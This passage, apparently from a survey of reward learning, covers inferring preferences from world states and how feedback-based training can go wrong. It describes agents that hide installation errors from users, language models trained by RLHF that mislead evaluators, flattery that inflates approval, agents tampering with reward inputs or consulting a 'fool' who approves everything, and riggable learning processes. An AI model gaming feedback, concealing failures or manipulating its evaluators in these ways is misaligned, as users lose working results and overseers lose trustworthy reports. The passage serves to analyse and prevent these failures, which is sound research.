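The simple method did surprisingly well. A snapshot of a running cheetah includes its speed, so copying the snapshot means running. Simulating the past helps most when it matters how a state came about. In the batteries world, the simple method inferred that the robot should not use up batteries, because it ignored what the missing battery had been used for. It also failed to reproduce a cheetah balancing on its front leg, whereas Deep RLSP learned this fairly well from a single state, judging by videos. Deep RLSP's results on the pole, though, varied so much between runs that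 the standard error was as large as the average.

Errors in the inverse models add up with each step backwards, so the main experiments went back at most ten steps. Results were worse with up to 30. For balancing and jumping, the policies that Deep RLSP learned while inferring the reward were much better than policies trained for longer on its final reward. The longer-trained policies tended to fall over, do forward flips or jump erratically. The inferred reward could therefore guide only a little optimization, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to supply an agent's objective.

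The algorithm also needed an accurate simulator. When the researchers replaced the simulator with a learned model of the world, the resulting behaviour didn't carry over to the original simulator. The observed states in all these experiments came from trained policies or from small worlds that the researchers had built, so these experiments didn't test how well either algorithm would interpret a room that a person had arranged.

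### Unfinished business and later approaches

RLSP assumes that Alice has finished her plan when the robot arrives, but real people rarely have. A robot that enters a kitchen while someone is cooking might conclude that the person wanted chopped onions on the counter, when the onions were only a step towards dinner.

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, drop this assumption. They consider paths from an unknown start through the observed state to a possible goal, and treat the snapshot as equally likely to have been taken at any point on the path. A figure standing next to a green key may therefore want the blue gem behind the door the key opens.

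Chandra and colleagues' algorithm also traces the past backwards, using a technique from computer graphics that follows rays of light from the camera back to the lamp. Earlier work had simulated people from their possible starting points and discarded every path that missed the observed state, which took over 300,000 simulated paths per goal on a board of 49 cells. The new algorithm got comparable results with ten. In three studies, its conclusions matched those of people who saw the same snapshots. However, each puzzle has a single goal, while a household has many wishes at once.

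Some recent work on household robots skips the simulation. In *RoboTidy* (2025), a vision-language model identifies which objects are in which containers, and a language model turns this into sorting rules for new objects. This needs no T and no hand-made features, but it has no likelihood for how the objects got there. If a toddler has filled a drawer with spoons and toy cars, the system has no step to prevent it from deriving a rule from that.

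*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Meng and Carreno-Medrano, 2025) models four reasons for an arrangement: an object fits well in the space, people use it often and want it within reach, it belongs with other things for the same task, or people would expect to find it there. The reasons matter when the robot has to place something new. If the good scissors are in the kitchen drawer because the owner uses them daily, a second pair for wrapping presents may belong elsewhere.

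Other researchers let people state their wishes. In *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for robots, the robot gets a written household memory that specifies where belongings should go, and uses the scene only to find what is out of place. *Pack It My Way* (2026), on robots that pack for people, describes human feedback as a way to learn objectives that a robot can't infer from the physical scene alone. When designers can get such information, using it is usually better than inferring wishes from the state. The state is most useful for the many things nobody thinks to write down.

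### When the agent has helped to make the state

Methods that simulate a past all assume that the user produced the observed state, which is no longer true once the robot starts work. In the example of the vase in the corridor, if the robot had stood guard during all ten passes and would have caught the vase every time, the vase would be intact with probability 1 whether or not the user cares about it. The likelihoods are equal, so the belief stays at 1/2.

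A robot that ignores its own part in this would raise its belief to 0.97. The error can also compound. Suppose ten unguarded passes have correctly raised the belief to 0.97, and the robot then guards the vase during the next ten. If it counts those passes as well, its belief rises to 0.999, although it has learned nothing new. If the robot instead knocks the vase over and later attributes the broken pieces to ten passes by the user, a belief of 1/2 falls to 0.09, and the robot will be less careful with the next vase.

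The remedy is to record which changes the agent caused, including accidents it prevented. If the robot logged that it guarded seven of the ten passes, only the other three count as evidence, and the belief rises to 0.74. In the likelihood formula, the transition probabilities then depend on the agent's recorded actions as well as the user's, so the agent's work no longer counts as evidence of what the user wants.

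A log can miss the robot's indirect influence on the house. A user may stop moving the vase out of the way because the robot is guarding it, or lock it in a cupboard because the robot is clumsy. Both are the user's own actions, but they are responses to the robot, and the designer needs a model of those responses to interpret them. A description of the house before deployment is therefore worth storing separately from later observations, because the robot can't have influenced that state. "Before deployment" has to mean before any version of the system was deployed, since a replacement robot enters a house that the old one helped to arrange.

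The designer also has to distinguish what the user chose from what the user could not prevent. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. Suppose a busy person's room is tidy with probability 0.1 if they care about tidiness and 0.02 if they don't. If the designer initially assigns probability 1/2 to the person caring, seeing a tidy room raises it to 0.83. Seeing a messy room lowers it only to 0.48, because a busy person's room is nearly always messy. States that take effort to produce or maintain are therefore much better evidence than states that arise without effort.

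The world can also suit people without anyone having arranged it. Shah and colleagues give the example of atmospheric oxygen, which people need but did not put there, so RLSP would not infer that they want it. When several people share a house, its state may not be what any of them wants. If one person wants the living room at 18 degrees and another wants it at 22, a thermostat set to 20 may suit neither. A method that assumes a single user, as RLSP and Deep RLSP do, would infer that somebody wanted 20.

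## Allowing for what the user did not see

The likelihood P(D | Θ*, S) connects feedback to the state of the world, but users react only to what they see of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball and evaluators judged its behaviour from a video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback.

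A user can also see everything and still be unable to judge it. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted mathematical proof that the reader isn't competent to check. In both cases, the user may react the same way to a success and to a failure that looks like one.

### From the state to the reaction

A reaction comes about in three steps:

S → O → B → D

O is the user's observation, and B is the belief the user forms from it about what happened. The intended reward matters only at the last step, when the user judges what they believe happened. The likelihood becomes:

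P(D | Θ*, S) = Σ P(O | S) · P(D | Θ*, B(O))

The sum runs over everything the user might observe in state S.

In an invented example, an agent has to back up a user's files, and the learner assigns probability 1/2 to each of two candidate rewards. Under the first, the user wants a backup, and under the second, the user only wants a screen without error messages. The backup fails, the agent displays "Done" anyway, and the user writes "Thanks".

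A learner that skips the middle steps estimates the probability of thanks directly from the failed backup. If that probability is 0.1 under the first candidate and 0.9 under the second, the probability that the user wants a backup falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The learner will then score a concealed failure almost as highly as a success. A learner that includes the middle steps accounts for the user seeing "Done" and believing it. Thanks then have probability 0.9 under both candidates, so the probability that the user wants a backup stays at 0.5.

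A naive reward model makes the same mistake. If 60% of backups succeed and users approve whenever they see "Done", an agent that reports its failures gets 60% approval, while one that always displays "Done" gets 100% even though no more of its backups succeed.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent is then trained to get high scores from the reward model.

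In their analysis the agent sees the full state at every step, while the user sees only an observation of it. After a sequence of observations o, the user assigns a probability B(s | o) to each history s that might have produced it. G(s) is the return, the total intended reward along that history. The user chooses between two sequences with the Boltzmann model, using the return they expect under their belief:

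believed return(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

Standard RLHF assumes that the user saw everything, so it treats the believed return as the real one. If each state always produces the same observation and the number of comparisons is unlimited, the best policy under the learned reward is the one with the highest apparent return. The apparent return is the believed return averaged over the histories the policy produces, and the intended return is the real return, G(s), averaged over the same histories.

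The two averages agree if the user knows exactly which policy the agent follows and reasons perfectly about its consequences. Such a user could give correct feedback without observing anything. Other users can be wrong in two directions, and Lang and colleagues define an error for each:

overestimation error = max(0, believed return − G(s))

underestimation error = max(0, G(s) − believed return)

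Lang and colleagues average the overestimation and underestimation errors over a policy's histories and compare the policy with a reference, here the best policy under the intended reward. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent return than the reference. The definition does not require intent to deceive. A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error than the reference but also a lower intended return, which means that it gives up too much intended return to inform the user. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

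Their main theorem covers the case where each state always produces the same observation. Suppose one policy is best by apparent return but not by intended return, and another is best by intended return but not by apparent return. Compared with the second, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because apparent return minus intended return equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The first policy has a higher apparent return and a lower intended return, so this difference is larger for it, and it must have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error or both.

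In the paper's first worked example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. Installing the driver adds 1 to the reward, and a working CUDA installation adds another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, or 5 + r if the assistant hides the failure by suppressing error messages, where r is the user's dislike of concealment. The user sees only the log, which is the same after a hidden failure as when the assistant stops after the driver. The user's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure when they see that log.

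The table follows from the paper's formulas with r = 1 and two of the settings that Lang and colleagues used in their experiments.

| After installing the driver, the assistant | Intended return (chance of success 0.5, suspicion 0.5) | Apparent return | Intended return (chance of success 0.1, suspicion 0.9) | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
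| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first setting the assistant should try the installation openly, but RLHF favours hiding the errors, which is deceptive inflation. A visible failure brings the total to −4, whereas a silent log has a believed return of 1 − suspicion × (5 + r). Hiding errors therefore has the higher believed return until the suspicion exceeds 5 / (5 + r), or 0.83 here. A user who thinks concealment is as likely as not is still far too trusting to prevent this. An agent that could tell users apart might hide errors only from the trusting ones, and the section on testing discusses this danger.

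More suspicion does not always help. In the second setting, the installation will probably fail, so the assistant should stop. But stopping now looks like a hidden failure, so RLHF favours overjustification, where the assistant makes a visible attempt that will probably go wrong, only to show that it is hiding nothing.

### When a model of the user's beliefs is enough

A designer could instead build the user's beliefs into the learner. Lang and colleagues asked how much such a learner could infer from unlimited comparisons if it were given the exact B(s | o).

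Comparisons reveal differences between believed returns and nothing else. If two return functions give the same believed return for every sequence of observations, the user's choices are identical under both, and no amount of data can separate them. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity:

ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

The first set, ker B, contains every change to the return function that leaves all believed returns unchanged. The second, im Γ, contains every return function that some assignment of rewards to states can produce. If the two sets share only the zero function, the choices determine the intended return up to a constant, which does not affect which policy is best.

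The CUDA example fails this condition. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the user considers them equally likely, a value of 10 for each fits the user's choices as well as 0 for success without suppression and 20 for success with it. A learner that settles on the second pair of values will hide errors even though its model of the user is correct.

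In the paper's other example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after Python. Here the learner can resolve the ambiguity because rewards belong to states, and the other logs, which have only one explanation each, determine the value of stopping. The learner can then work out the value of the silent success from the average.

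Lang and colleagues tested four settings of these examples with a simulated user. Standard RLHF chose a wrong policy in all four, while the learner that knew the user's beliefs chose the right policy in three of them. In one of those three, the theory predicted that some ambiguity remained, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also proved that a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return when there is no ambiguity. They found a case with remaining ambiguity in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF.

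All of this requires someone to specify B(s | o), which can differ from person to person. It cannot be determined from the feedback, for the same reason that the rest of the likelihood cannot be determined from a log. A user may approve because they value the result highly or because they are optimistic about what happened.

Lang and Forré describe a history by the strength of a few features, such as "the ball is grasped", because people don't form probabilities over complete histories of a computer system. The return is the sum of each feature's strength times its value to the user. Feedback follows the same sum, but with the strengths the user believes the features have. A learner with the information that the evaluators thought the ball was grasped can attribute their praise to grasping and train the hand to grasp the ball.

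The values can be recovered if the user's beliefs vary enough across observations that their linear combinations cover the mixtures of features that can occur. But if, for example, evaluators believe that a ball has been grasped exactly when it has been lifted, their feedback shows only the combined value of the two. Lang and Forré also show that the designer's model need not match the user's real beliefs, as long as it can represent every return function and feedback pattern the true model allows and its own ambiguity is zero. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large pretrained model, but their work is theoretical and does not test this.

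### Evaluators misled by trained models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the problem in real evaluators. They trained two language models of about 7 billion parameters, small for the time. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs.

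They trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and once with one based on general chatbot comparisons. A pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests, so they set the programming reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. For each task, they judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions, without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgments. The last column of the table counts only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

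| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

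The share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators didn't put in less effort, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). That model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actual correctness, it misled people far less often.

These results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found major bugs, which in their view made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one of the three settings and found no evidence for the original claims there, but they did not rerun the other two, which remain unresolved. The table still records how often people accepted wrong outputs from these models, but it is a poor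 guide to how often ordinary RLHF would produce such models.

The critics do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found this effect. RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%, while four kinds of misleading language became more common in a simulated marketplace: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression).

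### Asking after the outcome is known

A designer can wait to ask for a rating until the user has better evidence, instead of modelling the user's belief. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two values that a rating can reflect. The foresight value is the benefit the user expects, given what they believe after talking to the assistant. The hindsight value is the benefit estimated from information that doesn't come from the assistant. A sales assistant can raise the foresight value by exaggerating how good a television is, without making the television any better.

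Waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing people to bad ones may be unethical. The method therefore simulates them:

1. The assistant answers questions, and a real or simulated user decides what to do.
2. A world model, a language model that predicts outcomes, simulates what follows from the decision. Its prompt leaves out the conversation, so the assistant's claims can't influence the prediction.
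3. An evaluator sees the simulated outcome and then judges the conversation.
4. The assistant trains on these judgments instead of immediate ones.

Liang and colleagues tried this with shopping advice, restaurant recommendations and course advice. In each task, the assistant could see a table describing three options, and the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, the evaluator and the world model, and produced 10,000 training comparisons per task. True utility was 0 if the customer chose nothing, −1 if the choice did not meet their requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

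With immediate feedback in the shopping task, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one conversation, the trained assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, although neither did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the assistant truthfully said that no option had 8K resolution.

The researchers then tested two of the trained shopping assistants with 200 people. Each person received a requirement, questioned an assistant through prepared replies, and decided whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and they could return it.

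| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost the same, so they would not have shown which assistant was better. This is strong evidence that immediate approval can hide a large difference in usefulness, at least when the outcome is as clear as whether a television has 8K resolution.

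People who bought nothing received no further information. If an assistant wrongly talks a customer out of a suitable purchase, the customer may never find out, and a later rating will not correct the error. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the evaluator gets full information about the outcome, but real customers rarely learn how the options they rejected would have turned out.

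### Late outcomes and staged outcomes

Many outcomes take much longer to appear. In an invented example, an agent arranges roof repairs, and half of them are bad. A bad repair has a 5% chance of leaking within a month and an 80% chance of leaking within five years, while a good one never leaks. If the roof hasn't leaked after a month, the probability that the repair was bad falls only from 50% to 49%, but after five years without a leak it falls to 17%. A user who rates the repair after one month therefore knows little more about its quality than on the first day, and a rating after five years comes too late to train the agent that arranged it.

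A simulation can provide the five years of outcomes immediately, but then the feedback depends on forecasts that nobody can check in time. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant gains nothing by distorting its answers, because what it tells the user doesn't affect the world model's errors. But training can still favour options that the world model overrates. If the model wrongly predicts that a cheap sealant will last ten years, the assistant will learn to recommend it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may be insufficient for processes with many stages, and they leave simulations that adapt to the context for future work.

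The problem is harder when the agent can stage the outcomes that the user sees. A later rating, like an earlier one, depends on what the user observes and believes about the state, so asking later helps only if the agent cannot control the later observation. In the RLHS experiments, the simulator or the researchers supplied the outcome and the assistant could not alter it, so the results do not apply to an agent that can keep influencing what the user sees. Lang and colleagues also exclude this case from their analysis. Their example is a system that manages a person's money and falsely assures them that the money is growing. Asking that person again after a year gives the system another year to send false statements.

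The same thing can happen without a user. Everitt and colleagues use the term RF-input tampering (RF stands for reward function) for inappropriate influence on the information the reward function receives about the state. Suppose a camera counts the diamonds in the goal area of their board game. An agent that holds a picture of diamonds in front of the camera gets a high reward even though the goal area is empty. The reward function is correct and nobody has given false feedback, so neither a better likelihood nor a more careful user would solve the problem.

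The designer can take the later observation from a source that the agent cannot alter, such as a statement sent directly by the bank or an inspector chosen by the homeowner. An agent that knows when the inspector is coming could still patch the roof so that it stays dry until then. This is harder if inspections are unannounced, or if the inspector checks the repair itself as well as looking for leaks. Feedback about actions other than the agent's own, which a later section covers, also weakens the connection between the agent's actions and its score.

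## Checking whether the agent gains by influencing the feedback

An agent can raise its score without improving its work, for example by flattering the user, hiding an error message or patching a roof just before an inspection. A designer can check for this possibility before training the agent, starting with a diagram of the system. If the diagram doesn't rule it out, the designer puts in numbers and calculates whether the agent would gain. A more general test then compares what the system would conclude about the user under different policies.

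### Looking for a path through the feedback

The designer traces every path in the causal influence diagram backward from the reward to the agent's actions. Any path that passes through the feedback gives the agent a possible reason to influence the feedback.

In the basic diagram for a naive reward model, that path is A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → R₂. Because S₂ stands for the whole state, the path covers very different kinds of influence. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) uses separate arrows for the agent's influence on the person who gives the feedback, what that person observes, the feedback data on its way to the system, the reward model, and the observations that the reward model scores.

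The 2019 version of the reward tampering paper describes several invented cases. In one, an agent changes its user by giving them a drug that makes people approve of anything. In another, an AI system runs a city and learns from the preferences that citizens submit on a website. It discovers that it can submit preferences too, and soon approves all its own decisions. In a third, a robot finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds. It tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy luxury in the afterlife, and then asks which they want. The user would have answered "rocks" whatever they had wanted before, so the answer is no evidence of the intended reward, even though the robot did not alter the data.

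A missing path rules out an incentive to influence the feedback only if the diagram is correct. The designers of the city's website might have assumed that only citizens could submit preferences, and so left out the arrow from the AI system to the feedback data. Their diagram would then have ruled out the influence on the feedback that actually occurred.

The existence of a path shows only that an incentive to influence the feedback is possible. Everitt and colleagues therefore write that an agent with a naive reward model "may" have an incentive to tamper with feedback, and they note an exception for reward models that ignore what users say. The agent's influence can also lower its score, as when flattery annoys the user. An agent may also have an incentive that it isn't capable enough to act on.

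### What a visit to the fool is worth

The board with the expert and the fool has the path, so the next step is to calculate whether the agent gains by influencing the feedback. Suppose the board holds one rock and one diamond, the agent has time to bring both to the goal area, walking doesn't lower the score, and the score is counted once, at the end. The four possible users are equally likely. After visiting the expert, the agent brings in only the items the user wants, and after visiting the fool, it brings in both.

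| The user wants | Expert: observed and intended score | Fool: observed score | Fool: intended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both items | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the diamond | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the rock | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes the observed score visits the fool because it expects a score of 2 instead of 1. The user then gets 0 on average instead of 1, no better than if the agent had stayed where it was. This can happen even if the agent has no mistaken beliefs and knows that the fool approves of everything.

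The agent gains less by choosing the fool when the fool is more often right. If the user wants each item with probability p, the expert is worth 2p, and the fool is worth 2 by the observed score and 4p − 2 by the intended score. At p = 0.9, these values are 1.8, 2 and 1.6. The agent's observed gain is then only 0.2, which a slightly longer walk to the fool would cancel.

Everitt and colleagues work through a different simplification in an appendix to the 2019 version. The user wants either rocks or diamonds. The agent begins beside the expert, so it has already heard which one the user wants, and it has two actions left. It always succeeds in gathering a rock but finds a diamond only one time in four. The fool always says "rock". A successful gathering earns a reward of 1 if it matches the latest feedback.

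If the user wants diamonds, an agent that looks for diamonds twice expects a score of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. An agent that first visits the fool and then gathers a rock gets an observed score of 1 and an intended score of 0. The agent can therefore raise its observed score by replacing correct feedback that the system already has. It gains from doing so because rocks are easier to get than diamonds, so it would have no reason to visit the fool if the user wanted rocks.

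The agent's incentive to influence the feedback also depends on the length of the episode. With n actions, looking for diamonds earns n × q on average, where q is the chance of finding one with each action, and visiting the fool first earns n − 1. Suppose diamonds are much easier to find than in the appendix, with q = 0.9. Over five actions, looking for diamonds earns more (4.5 versus 4), but over twenty, visiting the fool earns more (19 versus 18). Visiting the fool uses up one action, but the easier goal then gives reward at every later step. A designer who calculates or tests only short episodes can therefore miss the incentive.

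### Comparing expected conclusions

Such calculations need a complete list of scores. A more general test leaves the scores out and asks whether the agent can predictably push the system towards a conclusion. For each policy π, the designer calculates the belief the system will hold on average once the feedback is in:

expected later belief = Σ P(D | π) · P(Θ* | D)

The sum runs over all feedback the user might give. P(D | π) is the actual probability of that feedback under the policy, and P(Θ* | D) is the posterior the system computes from it using its assumed likelihood. The result should be the same for every policy. If it isn't, the agent can shift the posterior, on average, by choosing a different policy.

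In an invented example, an assistant's answer is good according to the intended reward with probability 0.5. Users give a good answer a thumbs-up with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.3. Adding flattery doesn't change the answer's quality, but it raises the probability of a thumbs-up to 0.95 for a good answer and 0.9 for a bad one.

| | Plain answer | With flattery |
|---|---|---|
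| Chance of a thumbs-up | 0.60 | 0.925 |
| **Learner that ignores flattery** | | |
| Belief that the answer is good, after thumbs-up / none | 0.75 / 0.125 | 0.75 / 0.125 |
| Expected later belief | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| **Learner with the right likelihood** | | |
| Belief that the answer is good, after thumbs-up / none | 0.75 / 0.125 | 0.51 / 0.33 |
| Expected later belief | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the learner that ignores flattery, the figure of 0.70 is 0.925 × 0.75 + 0.075 × 0.125. Flattery makes thumbs-ups more common, and this learner still treats each one as strong evidence for its belief that the answer is good. An assistant rewarded in proportion to this belief gains 0.20 per answer by flattering. If the learner uses the right likelihood, a thumbs-up after flattery barely raises the belief, and a missing thumbs-up is some evidence of a bad answer. These two effects cancel exactly, so the assistant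 gains nothing by flattering.

The naive reward model on the board fails the same test. Before any visit, the expected worth of a diamond is 0. If the agent goes to the expert, the signal will be +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the expected signal is still 0. If it goes to the fool, the expected signal is +1.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues turn this test into a definition. They describe a learning process by the probability it gives each candidate reward function after a complete history h, meaning everything the agent has done and observed. R̄(h) is the average of the candidates, weighted by those probabilities. The process is unriggable if the sum

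Σ P(h | π) · R̄(h)

is the same for every policy π, from every point in the interaction onwards. Otherwise it is riggable, and the agent can steer the expected conclusion.

Uninfluenceable is a stricter property. Let μ be the environment, a full description of how the world responds to whatever the agent does. The agent doesn't know μ but learns about it. A process is uninfluenceable if its conclusions come entirely from beliefs about μ:

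P(Θ | h) = Σ P(Θ | μ) · P(μ | h)

Here Θ is a candidate reward function. The factor P(Θ | μ) is a fixed rule that connects facts to rewards, and the agent's actions can only change how much it learns about the facts. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because the agent can't expect to shift its belief about a fixed fact in a chosen direction.

In the paper's main example, a child choosing between two careers, banker and doctor, asks one parent for advice, and that parent's answer settles the matter. Being a banker is the easier way to earn reward, since it is worth 10 and being a doctor is worth 1. How the process behaves depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

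| Expected answers | Expected conclusion, asking the mother | Expected conclusion, asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents agree, on either career with equal probability | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
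| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and the child can learn it from either parent. If the child already knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask.

The argument for the middle row uses the environment in which the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. A child who asks the mother becomes certain of banker, and one who asks the father becomes certain of doctor. To match both outcomes, a fixed rule would have to assign both banker and doctor to this environment. No rule can do that, so the conclusion depends on whom the child asks as well as on the facts.

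The child follows the same rule in all three rows, and only the beliefs about the parents differ. A learning process that is harmless among users who agree may be riggable among users who predictably disagree, so a designer can't certify it once and reuse it anywhere.

### Reversing the goal without moving the average

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process in some ways. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin flip decides whether it plays white or black, and it is supposed to get a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can press a switch that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides, so it gets a reward of 1 if its opponent wins.

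With or without the switch, the agent ends up with the reward for a white win half the time and the reward for a black win the other half. The expected conclusion is the same, so the process is unriggable. The agent still has a good reason to press the switch, since losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

The reversal doesn't show up in the average, but a tester can find it by looking at each result of the coin flip separately. When the coin gives the agent white, the agent learns to want a white win if it left the switch alone and a black win if it pressed the switch. To make this comparison, the tester has to know the relevant facts, for instance because the test assigned the goals. The comparison also detects differences that aren't reversals. In the flattery example, the learner with the right likelihood gives a bad answer an average probability of 0.31 of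 being good if the answer was plain, and 0.50 if it came with flattery. The flattery made the thumbs less informative but didn't deceive the learner. A difference between policies is therefore a reason to check whether the agent has moved the conclusion away from the truth or just learned more under one policy than under the other.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart if the set of possible environments is large enough. The counterpart uses different reward functions and a different prior over environments, but it predicts the same observations and gives the same average reward function after every history. An agent therefore behaves the same way whichever of the two it optimizes.

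For the child who considers all four combinations of answers equally likely, the counterpart assigns these rewards:

| Mother / father would say | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Banker / banker | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| Doctor / doctor | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |
| They differ | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |

If the mother says banker, the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the expected reward is the average of the first and third rows, which is exactly the banker reward. The mathematics works, but the "facts" in this table are strange because the child loses reward for being a doctor when both parents recommend banking, even though neither parent said that should happen.

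The theorem also covers the chess agent, so that agent has an uninfluenceable counterpart, which presses the switch and loses on purpose. A process can therefore satisfy the stricter definition and still give the agent the wrong goal if the rule connecting facts to rewards is bad, so the designer has to check that rule separately.

### Giving up reward for certain

Riggable processes have a further defect. To state it, Armstrong and colleagues define the value of a policy as the expected score under whichever reward function the agent ends up with:

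value(π) = Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(Θ | h) · R(h; Θ)

The outer sum runs over histories and the inner one over candidate reward functions. R(h; Θ) is the score of the whole history h under candidate Θ.

Now suppose the child gets a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, under both careers. The mother will certainly say banker and the father doctor. Asking the mother then gives less reward whichever career is right, 9 instead of 10 for a banker and 0 instead of 1 for a doctor. The child still asks her, because 9 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor. In the paper's terms, the child sacrifices reward with certainty, because another policy would have been better under every reward function it could have learned.

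The best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. Every policy leads to the same expected reward function, so a policy that does better under each candidate also does better under their average, and the agent prefers it. Conversely, a process is riggable if and only if someone could replace its reward functions, keeping the rest of its structure, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

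A riggable process may therefore behave well with its current rewards. If banking and medicine paid the same and the mother imposed her penalty, the child would ask the father, and an observer would see nothing wrong. The problem would appear when the pay changed, so checking for riggability requires examining the learning process itself, not just behaviour under one set of rewards.

### Pointless questions and avoided ones

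Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a twelve-square board. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point, and the mother stands two squares east. Money lies to the north and is worth 10 to a banker, while a stethoscope lies to the south and is worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer fixes its reward function. If it never asks, it optimizes an equal mixture of the two rewards.

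The standard agents used this process unchanged. The researchers compared them with agents whose reward depends on what the mother would say if asked, whether or not they go to her. The researchers counted her answer as correct. Both kinds of agent learned by Q-learning, a common method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to. The researchers repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up. The table gives the values of the best policies.

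| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Its nominal score | Its correct score | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
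| Both the same, either career equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks four extra steps to hear the mother's answer, even though it already knows what she would say, while the comparison agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent takes the detour because the process gives full weight to the banker reward only after the mother has spoken.

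The second row is more worrying. The agent has learned in training that either parent will say doctor, so it asks neither. Without an answer, half of its reward function still comes from banking, and taking the money earns a nominal 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the correct reward, it gets 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. The agent gains by leaving the question open, without deceiving anybody or tampering with any data, so a designer who looks only for false feedback would miss this.

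In the third row the process is unriggable, and the agent asks the father because he is closer. When the parents agree, which happens half the time, his answer is correct and the agent averages 5.2. When they disagree, it averages −0.3. Its overall average is therefore 2.45, about half of what the agent calculates it will get. In a deployed system, the nearer parent might correspond to a group of users who answer quickly and whose wishes differ from everyone else's.

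These results depend on tiny worlds in which each agent trains until it has learned what both parents will say. But they show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds these policies without any special ability to plan or deceive. The experiments in later sections address how often larger systems would do so.

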